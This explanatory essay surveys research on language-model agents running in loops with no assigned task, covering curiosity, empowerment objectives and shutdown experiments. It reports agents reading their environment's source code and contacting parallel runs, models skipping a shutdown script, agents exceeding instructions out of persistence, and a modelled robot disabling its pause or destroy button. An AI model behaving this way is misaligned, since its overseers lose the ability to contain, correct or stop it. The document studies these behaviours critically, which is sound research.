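A language model receives text, produces a reply and then does nothing until it is called again. Engineers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and memory, carries out the actions it chooses and calls it again with the results. An ordinary scaffold stops when the model signals that its task is finished, but engineers can also write one that calls the model again every time it ends its turn.

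A loop that prompts a model to go on whenever it ends its turn can produce constant activity, even if the model has no tendency to continue. A model with a 10% chance of ending its turn at each step would reach 100 steps without the loop about once in 38,000 runs, but with the loop it would do so every time. The agents in earlier sections acted on formulas that rewarded activity, whereas a busy language-model agent may have no such objective. Its behaviour could come from the prompt, the loop or the model's training, and the best way to separate these causes is to change one while keeping the others fixed.

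### Ten cycles with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents could store notes for later cycles and send messages to a human operator, who gave brief replies. They couldn't run code or affect anything else. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
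|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one of the project runs, o3 designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code, since it couldn't run it. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes instead and then designed a better experiment. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, to theories of consciousness.

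Szeider calls these patterns spontaneous, but the prompt and the loop account for some of what the agents did. He told each agent in the prompt that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose for itself what to explore. The scaffold also used a template for reflecting and planning, and fed the result into the next cycle. No agent could end its run, so the experiment couldn't show whether any would have chosen to.

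The differences between models are more informative because all six had the same prompt and loop. These differences probably reflect training, as Szeider also concludes. Agreement between runs of the same model is weaker evidence than it seems, because Szeider used settings that make a model nearly always pick its most likely next word, so repeated runs should start out very similar. Even so, Grok behaved differently in each of its three runs.

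No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to persist beyond its session. The lack of requests is the more informative result, because the agents sent the operator about 79 messages and could have asked in any of them. The lack of escape attempts is less surprising, because the agents had no tools for escaping and nobody threatened to shut them down. They also knew that the scaffold would call them again after each reply, so they had nothing to gain within the run by trying to continue.

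### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen agents far more to do. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.7 running in a coding assistant, and it controlled a body on a simulated island for thirty hours. It used text commands to walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the scaffold reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, but the agent kept its notes.

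The researchers set no task, but they gave each agent a file that described it as "naturally curious", easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever the model ended its turn, the scaffold sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

The agents climbed, built towers, laid out patterns on the ground and invented versions of basketball and bowling. They also tested the island's physics. One agent noticed that a block it threw mid-jump flew unusually high. The agent suspected that the block inherited its body's speed, and checked this by throwing another block while falling. That block rose less. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this trick.

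Agent 12, by contrast, drew a figure on the ground with the cubes in 25 consecutive sessions, each time checking its notes to choose a shape it hadn't made before. It never got onto a raised platform, because early on it had recorded as a verified fact that jumping was useless for climbing. An agent can thus seek variety in one activity while a mistaken note keeps it from exploring much of its world.

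The experiment provides little evidence about hoarding because the agents couldn't accumulate cubes. Almost all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, and one described the supply as unlimited. They used the cubes for building, but every cube they had made disappeared at the next reset.

Agents behaved more worryingly in some early runs, before the researchers isolated them from the rest of the computer. Some read the source code of their world, others came across parallel runs and started interacting with them, and some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment. Szeider's agents never had a comparable opportunity, so their good behaviour doesn't show that they would have stayed within their environment if they had been able to leave it.

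### What the agents learned

The agents' activity on the island helped with later tasks, so it did more than keep them busy. Cloos and colleagues compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen newcomers that ran the same model but had empty notes. Each agent had an hour to work on a goal the researchers set.

| Goal | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
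| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

Since the model's weights never changed, any difference in performance had to come from the notes. To confirm this, the researchers deleted particular entries. When they removed every mention of making cubes with the rock from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals stayed the same. Removing the mid-jump throw from another agent's notes raised the time it needed to land a block from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. A third agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted its false belief that it had to throw blocks into place.

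These gains show that an agent's unassigned activity isn't necessarily useless just because no task required it at the time. They don't show that the agents played in order to learn, since someone who wanders around a city for fun also finds the way faster afterwards.

### Separating the prompt, the loop and the training

To test the effect of the prompt, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with a much shorter prompt and without the file about curiosity. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the longer prompt and the file probably weren't what made the agents active, though five runs could easily miss a modest effect. Some encouragement also remained, since the agents still had note files with instructions to record techniques for future use and still received automatic requests to continue.

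Nobody ran the island agents without the loop, but their behaviour suggests that the thirty hours of activity depended on both its repeated requests and regular context clearing. The model frequently indicated that it was done and ended its turn. In long sessions it became less active after a few hours and often idled, so the researchers cleared its context every hour.

Some agents found a way to rest even though the scaffold didn't let them stop. After building a spiral galaxy out of cubes, one wrote that it was resting at the edge, then answered request after request with a single dot and took no action in the world. The researchers had warned the agents in the prompt not to waste time in an endless exchange with the automatic reply. A dot was about the shortest answer the agent could give, and the closest it could come to doing nothing. An agent with a strong drive to stay busy would have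 had no reason to send one.

Training also affects what agents do. With the same curiosity file and the same kind of loop, five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of activities. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their notes. These agents also ran in different coding assistants with their own built-in prompts, so the model may not be the only cause. But a comparison among Claude models also suggests that the model matters. An AI judge gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of the smaller Haiku 4.5 for playful behaviour over ten hours.

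In a smaller experiment, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*) instructed an agent built on a small model, Qwen3-4B, to set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising prime, perfect or square numbers. These are common exercises in training data, which helps explain where self-chosen tasks come from. The agent explored the files around it only if the prompt encouraged this, and then often got stuck reading the same ones.

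The agent also repeated tasks because it sometimes failed to record that it had finished one, and so proposed it again in the next run. An observer who saw only the repetition might have mistaken it for a fixation. Results were most varied when the agent stored the task, the action and the outcome together.

### Whether the agents investigate

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* argues that current language-model agents explore by chance and not out of curiosity. It mainly distinguishes taking varied actions from improving a model of the world. A language model's weights stay fixed during a run, so although the agent can try many things and read the results, the function that turns text into predictions doesn't change.

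One objection is that a language model predicts better as relevant observations build up in its context, which looks like learning. The paper accepts that this can count as updating a prediction, but it also requires a curious agent to choose actions because it expects to learn from them, and to keep what it learns beyond the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. Learning in context meets neither requirement by itself. For fully open-ended curiosity, the agent must also choose its own questions.

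The island agents meet some of these requirements, at least in their behaviour. They chose what to look into, and they used notes to keep their discoveries across the hourly resets. They also seem to have chosen the test with falling throws for what it would reveal. But the model has read many descriptions of experiments, so it might produce a sensible test by imitation, without estimating how much it would learn.

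*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* proposes a test for curiosity. Researchers could offer an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. If the agent has a separate signal for expected learning, the preference should disappear when they remove that signal. For systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, the paper concludes that curiosity has not been demonstrated, though it may exist.

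Agents with an assigned task often ignore unexpected information, even when it would solve the task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of several benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, they saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

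An agent that regarded the planted solution as cheating would also score low, so these figures don't measure curiosity alone. But the tools in the scaffold, the amount of computation and the training data all affected the results, and the settings that made agents most responsive to surprises also gave the best scores on the ordinary benchmarks. The low scores are therefore at least partly due to a general failure to react to unexpected information. Such a failure is hard to reconcile with a strong built-in drive for novelty.

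### Scores for curiosity, self-preservation and power-seeking

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models from 0 to 1 on five unwanted motives. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors. Scores for curiosity were generally low. Scores for self-preservation and power-seeking were intermediate and varied a lot between models. The highest scores, often around or above 0.5, were for favouring AI over humans and for telling users what they want to hear.

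The names of these scores can be misleading. Half of the curiosity score measures how often a model asked for clarification on 200 ambiguous questions, which most users would welcome. The other half comes from 150 multiple-choice questions where exploring something unknown would reduce safety. A model could therefore score fairly high by taking care to understand what users meant.

The tests for the other two motives are closer to the concerns about activity-maintaining objectives:

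- For self-preservation, the researchers counted how often a model refused a simulated mission that endangered its own continuity. They also took dilemmas on which it answered consistently, attached a threat to its survival to its usual answer, and counted how often it switched.
- For power-seeking, they gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions about power in situations with no obvious task. They also asked it to plan tasks under growing pressure, and scored how readily it planned to gather resources or give itself more power.

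The questions that give the model no task come closest to testing whether it values power for its own sake, but all these tests record only what a model writes about a described situation. Szeider's agents could have asked a real operator for more capabilities, but they never did.

Extended reasoning made the scores worse, raising the average across the five motives by 18% to 33% in three Qwen models that can run with or without it. The largest increase was in favouring AI, so the result doesn't show that extended reasoning mainly strengthens self-preservation.

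Huang and colleagues multiplied the average motive score by scores for dangerous capabilities and for evading monitoring. The overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These are less reassuring than they look, because a model with 0.5 on all three factors would score only 0.125. Across models, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with the failure rate in 400 simulated cases, where failure meant doing something dangerous without being caught.

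That correlation supports using the combined score as a warning sign, but it is not good evidence of motives that arise without prompting, because the researchers wrote many of the scenarios to push the model towards harm. In one, they told the agent to keep a hidden copy of malicious code, so a model that did this may only have been following instructions.

### Training agents not to stop early

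Developers have good reason to discourage agents from giving up. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues tested sometimes abandoned vague tasks too soon, and the computer-control agent described earlier lost points for stopping before finishing its task. But training agents to keep going may also teach them to push past limits.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 0.05 for each step. It runs into an obstacle and can either stop and report it or try a five-step workaround that succeeds 20% of the time. Stopping is worth 0 and the workaround is worth 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the agent stops. If the agent also loses 1 point for ending with the task unfinished, stopping is worth −1 and the workaround is worth 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.25 = −0.85, so the agent tries the workaround.

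The numbers are the same if the workaround uses a password that nobody authorised the agent to use. Unless the reward also depends on whether the agent had permission, the penalty for stopping makes both authorised and unauthorised workarounds more attractive. Training of this kind rewards persistence at a task rather than activity itself, so it gives the agent no reason to keep running once the task is done.

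It is plausible, but much less clear, that training agents to persist causes them to overreach in practice. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that had exceeded routine instructions. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, which is a possible explanation rather than a finding about training. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with different penalties for stopping early, then block their tasks and count how often each copy took an unauthorised route.

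### Stopping a model in mid-task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the most direct evidence on shutdown, an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. Models worked through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

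Schlatter and colleagues conclude that some leading models may resist shutdown under certain conditions, and that this resistance can be hard to remove. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the evidence suggests some resistance, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates this finding from the stronger claims that some future systems will probably resist shutdown unless developers intervene substantially, and that they will do so even when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Skipping a shutdown script to finish a set of questions is much less extreme than resisting shutdown when that would cause an existential catastrophe.

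The experiment also leaves the motive unclear. Shutdown would have ended both the model's activity and its work on the questions, so a model could have resisted for the sake of either. The four-premise argument about activity-maintaining objectives concerns only an attachment to running. Other situations would separate the two:

| Situation | Agent attached only to its task | Agent attached only to running |
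|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after the task is finished | Accepts | Resists |
| Shutdown in mid-task, with another agent ready to finish equally well | Accepts | Resists |
| The user cancels the task but leaves the agent on | Resists | Accepts |
| The assigned task is to shut itself down | Complies | Resists |

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) covers part of the third situation. It tested agents built on six models while they worked on websites. Partway through, the user added to the request, revised it or withdrew part of it. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions, or gave answers that no longer matched what the user wanted.

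Further messages from the user generally improved the agents' success, though unevenly. This suggests that the agents were willing to change course but had trouble keeping track, even though their behavior can look like stubborn attachment to the original task. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found similar weaknesses when it cut short a model's reasoning or changed the problem midway. Models that did well without interruptions could do much worse with them, and the paper attributes many of the errors to recurring failures such as panic and self-doubt. These problems of ability still matter for safety, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction to stop may do as much damage as one that ignores it.

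The island offers indirect evidence about the first situation. When the model had no task left, it often ended its turn, and the scaffold had to prompt it to continue. An agent that wanted to keep running would have had little reason to stop, unless it had learned to expect another prompt. Ending a turn is also easier to accept than a permanent shutdown, and the agents knew that their notes would survive each reset. Near the end of one session, an agent noticed that the reset would erase the blocks it had scattered across a plain. It took a last walk among them, threw one into the sky and wrote "See you in the next session".

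## Proposals to use curiosity or empowerment for safety

Some people hope to use these drives as safeguards. Jürgen Schmidhuber and Elon Musk have suggested that a curious enough machine would spare people because it would find them interesting. Other researchers want machines to maximise people's empowerment, which is how much their actions can affect what they later observe.

### Curiosity about people

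The Hindu's 2017 article *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* takes its title from Schmidhuber's view. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he predicted that advanced AIs would at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that created them. They would lose interest once they understood it, and other AIs would become their most interesting source of information.

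This loss of interest follows from Schmidhuber's own reward for learning progress, which would protect people only while they still had something to teach. After that, he relies on indifference to keep them safe. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that people take little interest in ants but don't kill them just for being less intelligent, and that ants are still very numerous. But people destroy ants' nests when they want the land, so a machine's indifference would be safe only for those who have nothing it could use.

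Elon Musk presented curiosity as the safety plan for his company xAI. In April 2023, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (TheBlaze, *Elon Musk launches new AI start-up*). That July he announced xAI, whose stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). He also said that the safest AI would be maximally curious and truth-seeking (CMSWire, *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*).

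He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because a machine trained to be good might become the opposite. Some researchers call this reversal the Waluigi effect, after the evil double of a video game character.

Musk still defended the idea in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why an AI wouldn't find something else more interesting than people. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only slightly more robots, all much alike, and would lose the information about how humanity might develop. He added that an AI might not keep to its mission and that he didn't expect people to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

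In August 2026 he reportedly went further, telling staff at a meeting that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division, the successor to xAI, therefore had to build it first (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*). Landymore objects that if nobody can control such an AI, it makes no difference who builds it. It could make a difference if the builder still chose the AI's values, which Musk told Patel was worth trying. The case for building it first would then depend on whether curiosity is a good value to choose.

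### What else might satisfy a curious machine

Musk usually compares people with rocks, which are much less interesting. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying people, a machine might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. The visit-count bonus described earlier would favor lizard-people if it treated each human life as another visit to the same state. The millionth human life would then earn 0.001, while the first lizard-person would earn 1.

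A machine with enough room could keep both, as Patel also suggested to Musk, but it might still mistreat the people it kept. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander notes, and their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious machine might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it might later move on to harmful experiments. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of contented rats, saw what happened, and went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

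*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* adds that people seem more curious about conflict than harmony, judging by their fiction. An AI with the same preference might leave poverty in place to see what desperate people do, or stop ageing for only a few people to see how a society with an immortal elite works.

A machine also does not need living people to study them. Alexander thinks it might scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations. This answers Musk's point about lost information, because the machine would keep the information without keeping the people alive. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about truth-seeking. Happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that valued truth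 above all else would have better uses for the resources they need.

Yudkowsky has also described a machine that satisfies its curiosity without people or simulations by decoding puzzles it made itself. It could build a device that encrypts a million zeros with a secret key of 256 random bits, displays the result and then reveals the key. The digits look random until the key is revealed. The machine can then reproduce all million of them from the key and a short program. This is enormous progress in prediction, but it teaches the machine nothing about the world outside the device.

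The scrambled digits become predictable, unlike the random pixels on a noisy television, so even a machine rewarded for learning progress receives the full reward. The machine can also have the device pick a new key any number of times.

### Getting the right curiosity into a machine

These objections assume that engineers could make a machine maximally curious. Alexander doubts it, because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI that explores jungles for lost cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune may have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could satisfy that goal by emptying the solar system, since there would be no atoms left to locate.

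*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that a formula for curiosity won't help, because people's curiosity depends on their values. Most people would rather hear what one acquaintance said about another than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. To make an AI find the right things interesting, a designer would have to specify those preferences and make sure the AI adopted them, which is the alignment problem with "interesting" in place of "good".

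The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book If Anyone Builds It cites xAI's own chatbot, Grok, as an example of failure. It recounts that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI told it not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims. The episode is good evidence that written instructions can have unintended effects, but weaker evidence about curiosity, because nobody had trained Grok to be maximally curious.

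Alexander also responds to the worry that an AI's goals could flip into their opposites. He sees little evidence that this happens, and argues that a curious AI would be no safer if it did. With its goal reversed, it would prefer boring things, and might sterilise the Earth to replace cities with dust.

Alexander's most practical argument is about reversibility. If an AI follows orders, its owner can order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. If curiosity is its only goal, it has no reason to obey. Alexander likes the aim of understanding the universe and would be happy for an AI to have it, but he doesn't want it to be the whole safety plan.

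### Boredom as a brake

A related hope is that a machine with a pointless or harmful goal would eventually get bored of it. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers an AI that wants to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It argues that boredom is part of human biology, not a feature of every possible mind. An AI might have nothing like it, or might be bored by different things.

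If a machine earns 1 point for each cube, the millionth cube earns as much as the first, so the machine has no incentive to stop. Adding a novelty bonus of 1/√n for the nth cube doesn't change that, because the total reward per cube falls from 2 towards 1 but never below it. The machine would lose its incentive to get more cubes only if the 1-point reward itself shrank.

Suppose the machine's only reward for making the nth cube is 1/√n. By the 100th cube, the reward has fallen to 0.1, and the machine will switch to any activity with a higher one. That activity could be harmless or worse than making cubes. A machine that gets bored in this way would also abandon useful work. Musk told Patel, perhaps half in jest, that engineers probably shouldn't make a self-driving car too intelligent, because it might get bored of being a car.

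### Three replacements for the laws of robotics

Empowerment offers a different approach because a designer can apply it to someone other than the machine. Under the three laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself when the other two laws allow it. Engineers can't easily program these laws because a robot would have to understand words like "harm". *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes replacing each law with a quantity that a robot could compute.

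| Quantity the robot tries to raise | Whose actions | Whose observations | Law it roughly replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | Don't harm people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Obey people |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Protect yourself |

On the open grid used earlier, a robot standing on a neighbouring square cuts a person's one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2. A robot that maximises human empowerment therefore steps out of the way.

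In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser that was harmless to the robot blocked a person's path. When the person was near the beam, human empowerment was highest if the robot stood in it, because the person could then walk past. When the person was too far away to reach the beam, blocking it had no such benefit. The robot only needed a model of where the person could go, and had not been told how lasers harm people.

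In another simulation, a safety mechanism turned the robot off whenever a person came within a certain distance. The robot's own empowerment was zero inside that circle and low nearby, so a robot that maximised it would keep away from people. Transfer empowerment, however, was slightly higher in a ring at the edge of the circle, where the person could stop the robot by stepping forward and release it by stepping back. Unlike most of the drives covered so far, maximising transfer empowerment would give a robot a reason to stay where a person could turn it off.

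Salge and Polani point out that the robot's control over its own position begins to fall exactly where the person's control over that position begins to rise, because two agents can't both have full control of the same thing. They therefore advise against rewarding the robot for influencing what a person observes, which could encourage it to take control away from the person.

They also describe a computer-controlled companion that Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues built for a dungeon game. The companion assumed that the player's next action was random, so it kept out of the player's line of fire. It did this less once its designers made it assume that the player wouldn't kill it. When it maximised only its own empowerment, it would not follow the player into a narrow corridor. Adding a reward for its influence on the player fixed this.

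When enemies threatened both of them, the companion saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, then rescued the player. Asimov's order of priority would forbid this, but a player might well accept minor damage to keep the companion alive. The designers got this behaviour from a weighted sum of the different kinds of empowerment, and Salge and Polani know of no obviously correct weights.

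"Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics" suggests that, with a long enough time horizon, a robot designed only to maintain human empowerment might also protect itself and respond to people, because it can't help them later if it breaks down or ignores them. This is a conjecture, and the calculations are hardest over long horizons. With a short horizon, the robot would oppose any rule that restricts people now to benefit them later, such as a limit on pollution. The robot must also recognise people and model what they can perceive and do. The simulations show what the empowerment measures favour in simple rooms and games, not how people would fare with a real robot that used those measures.

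### When helping one person disempowers another

Most tests of this idea have involved one person and one machine. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. The simulated world was a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, and whenever either reached theirs, a new one appeared elsewhere. An assistant learned to help the user, and its reward did not depend on the bystander.

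The assistant learned under one of two objectives. With empowerment maximisation, it was rewarded for the influence of the user's actions on what happened three steps later. With goal inference, it worked out where the user was going and helped them get there. To measure the effect on the bystander, the researchers computed

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with discounting. They counted the bystander as disempowered if D was above zero. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

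| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: empowerment maximisation | Bystander disempowered: goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective made no significant difference for the first two assistants but a large difference for the last two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference must come from what the assistants learned to do. An assistant with few abilities has few ways to hurt the bystander, whatever its objective, but one that can freeze people can easily hurt the bystander, and its objective determines whether it does.

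Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that cares only about the user reaching a particular goal gains by freezing the bystander, whose movements interfere with that goal. The empowerment assistant had less to gain, they suggest, because it estimated the user's future influence on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, and so had already allowed for those movements. The low figure of 27% may also be partly due to the comparison with a random assistant, which will sometimes use its power to freeze people and so makes it easier for a trained assistant to look good.

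The assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. One that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user had nothing to gain from that square. Neither assistant was rewarded for hurting the bystander. The percentages count layouts in which the bystander lost any influence, so they don't show how serious the losses were.

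One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

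### A fair measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to build a concern for everyone into the objective from the start. They also replace information with something closer to the everyday meaning of power, the ability to get what one wants. The robot doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals. It considers every goal a person might have and estimates C, the discounted chance that the person would reach that goal. A person's power is then

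I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, someone who can be sure of reaching any one of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the person has 0 bits, no more than someone with a single certain option.

The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

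where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure opposes inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is about −0.09, so the robot prefers the equal split. No gain to the first person, however large, could make up for the second person losing their last bit. A further formula combines these totals over time and uncertainty, and the robot tends to choose actions that raise the result.

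This has some attractive consequences. Because the robot accounts for human error, it avoids offering more options than people can handle and sometimes asks them to confirm an order. A robot that maximised the original form of empowerment would have no reason to ask. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Obeying at once then gives a value of about 0.89, while asking for one confirmation gives about 0.96. Asking twice is slightly worse than asking once.

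The results about shutdown are mixed. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of their model, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It also disables the pause button if it estimates that people are too likely to use the buttons, or would lose too much power while it was paused. Salge and Polani's conjecture that a robot would protect itself for people's sake therefore holds in this small model.

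In their conclusion, Heitzig and Potham list "sometimes refusing to be destroyed or even paused" among the possible effects of their objective, along with manipulating people's beliefs. They add that it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since the agent would do these things only when doing so increased human power as the objective measures it.

That defence is weak because the robot judges the effect of a pause with its own model of the world, and people are most likely to want a pause when they suspect that the model is wrong. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would resist a pause for the reason Heitzig and Potham give. They acknowledge that a flawed world model could lead to "wishful thinking", and call for independent attempts to break the approach. They have no experiments yet, so the behaviour of a large system with this objective is unknown.

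### Whether having options is all that people want

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI, has argued that empowering people is almost all that alignment requires. Money, knowledge, status and good health help with nearly any long-term plan, so a machine that increases people's power over the future will usually serve their values without needing to know them. Such a machine would also avoid many imagined catastrophes, because killing or imprisoning people would reduce their power. He accepts that this approach works only for the long term, and would use a learned model of human values for what people want now.

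The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objects that people also want things for their own sake. Evolution may have given us curiosity and a sense of fun because they tended to increase our ancestors' options, but we don't have fun in order to gain options. A machine that aimed only to empower us would have different goals for us than we have for ourselves. It might prefer us to accumulate resources and never spend them, or try to make us hungrier for power.

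Even a modest plan can require giving up options. Someone who boards a submarine for a holiday can't leave until it surfaces, and someone who spends $100 on dinner no longer has the money. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment may therefore wait at a crossroads instead of choosing a road, and an assistant rewarded for people's empowerment has a similar reason to keep them from committing to a plan.

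Yuqing Du and colleagues saw a version of this in a game where players land a spacecraft on the moon. They gave players a software copilot whose reward combined success at the task with the player's empowerment. When empowerment had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft in the air can move in more directions than one that has landed.

Cannell replies that the game is too short to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew had years of work ahead of them on the surface, landing safely would give them far more options than hovering until they crashed. This is a good answer for the lander but not for the dinner, which leaves the diner with fewer options however far ahead the machine looks. Cannell's proposal would have to rely on its learned model of short-term wishes to determine when people may spend what they have, so that model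 would have to represent what they want.

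## Whether an agent would do nothing without a drive to act

Some philosophers and psychologists think an agent without a drive to be active would have no reason to do anything. If they are right, a designer who tries to make a machine safer by removing every goal meant to keep it active will make it useless. The best-known version of this claim began as an objection to a theory of the brain.

### The dark-room problem

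According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things survive by keeping surprise low. Surprise is again −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a creature's model of the world gave to what the creature sensed. Free energy, which a brain could calculate, is an upper limit on surprise. Predictive processing, a closely related theory, holds that the mind's main job is to reduce errors in its predictions. Critics asked why people don't then find a dark, silent room and stay in it, since nothing there would surprise them.

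*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the debate as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, who speaks for Friston, answers that surprise depends on the model as well as the room. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 1/1,000 to being in the dark and divides the rest equally among 16 forest scenes. A moment in the dark then has a surprise of about 10 bits, and a moment in the forest about 4 bits. The animal's surprise is lower in the forest, even though the forest varies more. For a cave beetle whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the dark has a surprise of only about 0.01 bits. Cave-dwelling species exist, as the physicist points out, and evolution has fitted their models to caves.

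The information theorist replies that this makes the theory too flexible. He imagines four robot cameras at a football match, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one camera crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. The second does nothing, because blobs are unsurprising under its model. The third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth identifies the blob as an elephant and flees. If any behaviour reduces surprise under some model, the theory doesn't predict behaviour until somebody specifies the model.

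The physicist answers that evolution does this, because only one model has the lowest free energy in a given environment. The philosopher isn't convinced, since many species live in the same wood and each is well adapted in its own way.

### Whether the reply explains too much

*The Problems with Prediction* divides the dark-room problem into three questions: why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't avoid all stimulation, why it would play or explore, and whether the answers leave the theory with any content. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* also separates the first two. Friston's reply answers the first well but not the second, because an animal that expects a forest could still sit under the same tree all day.

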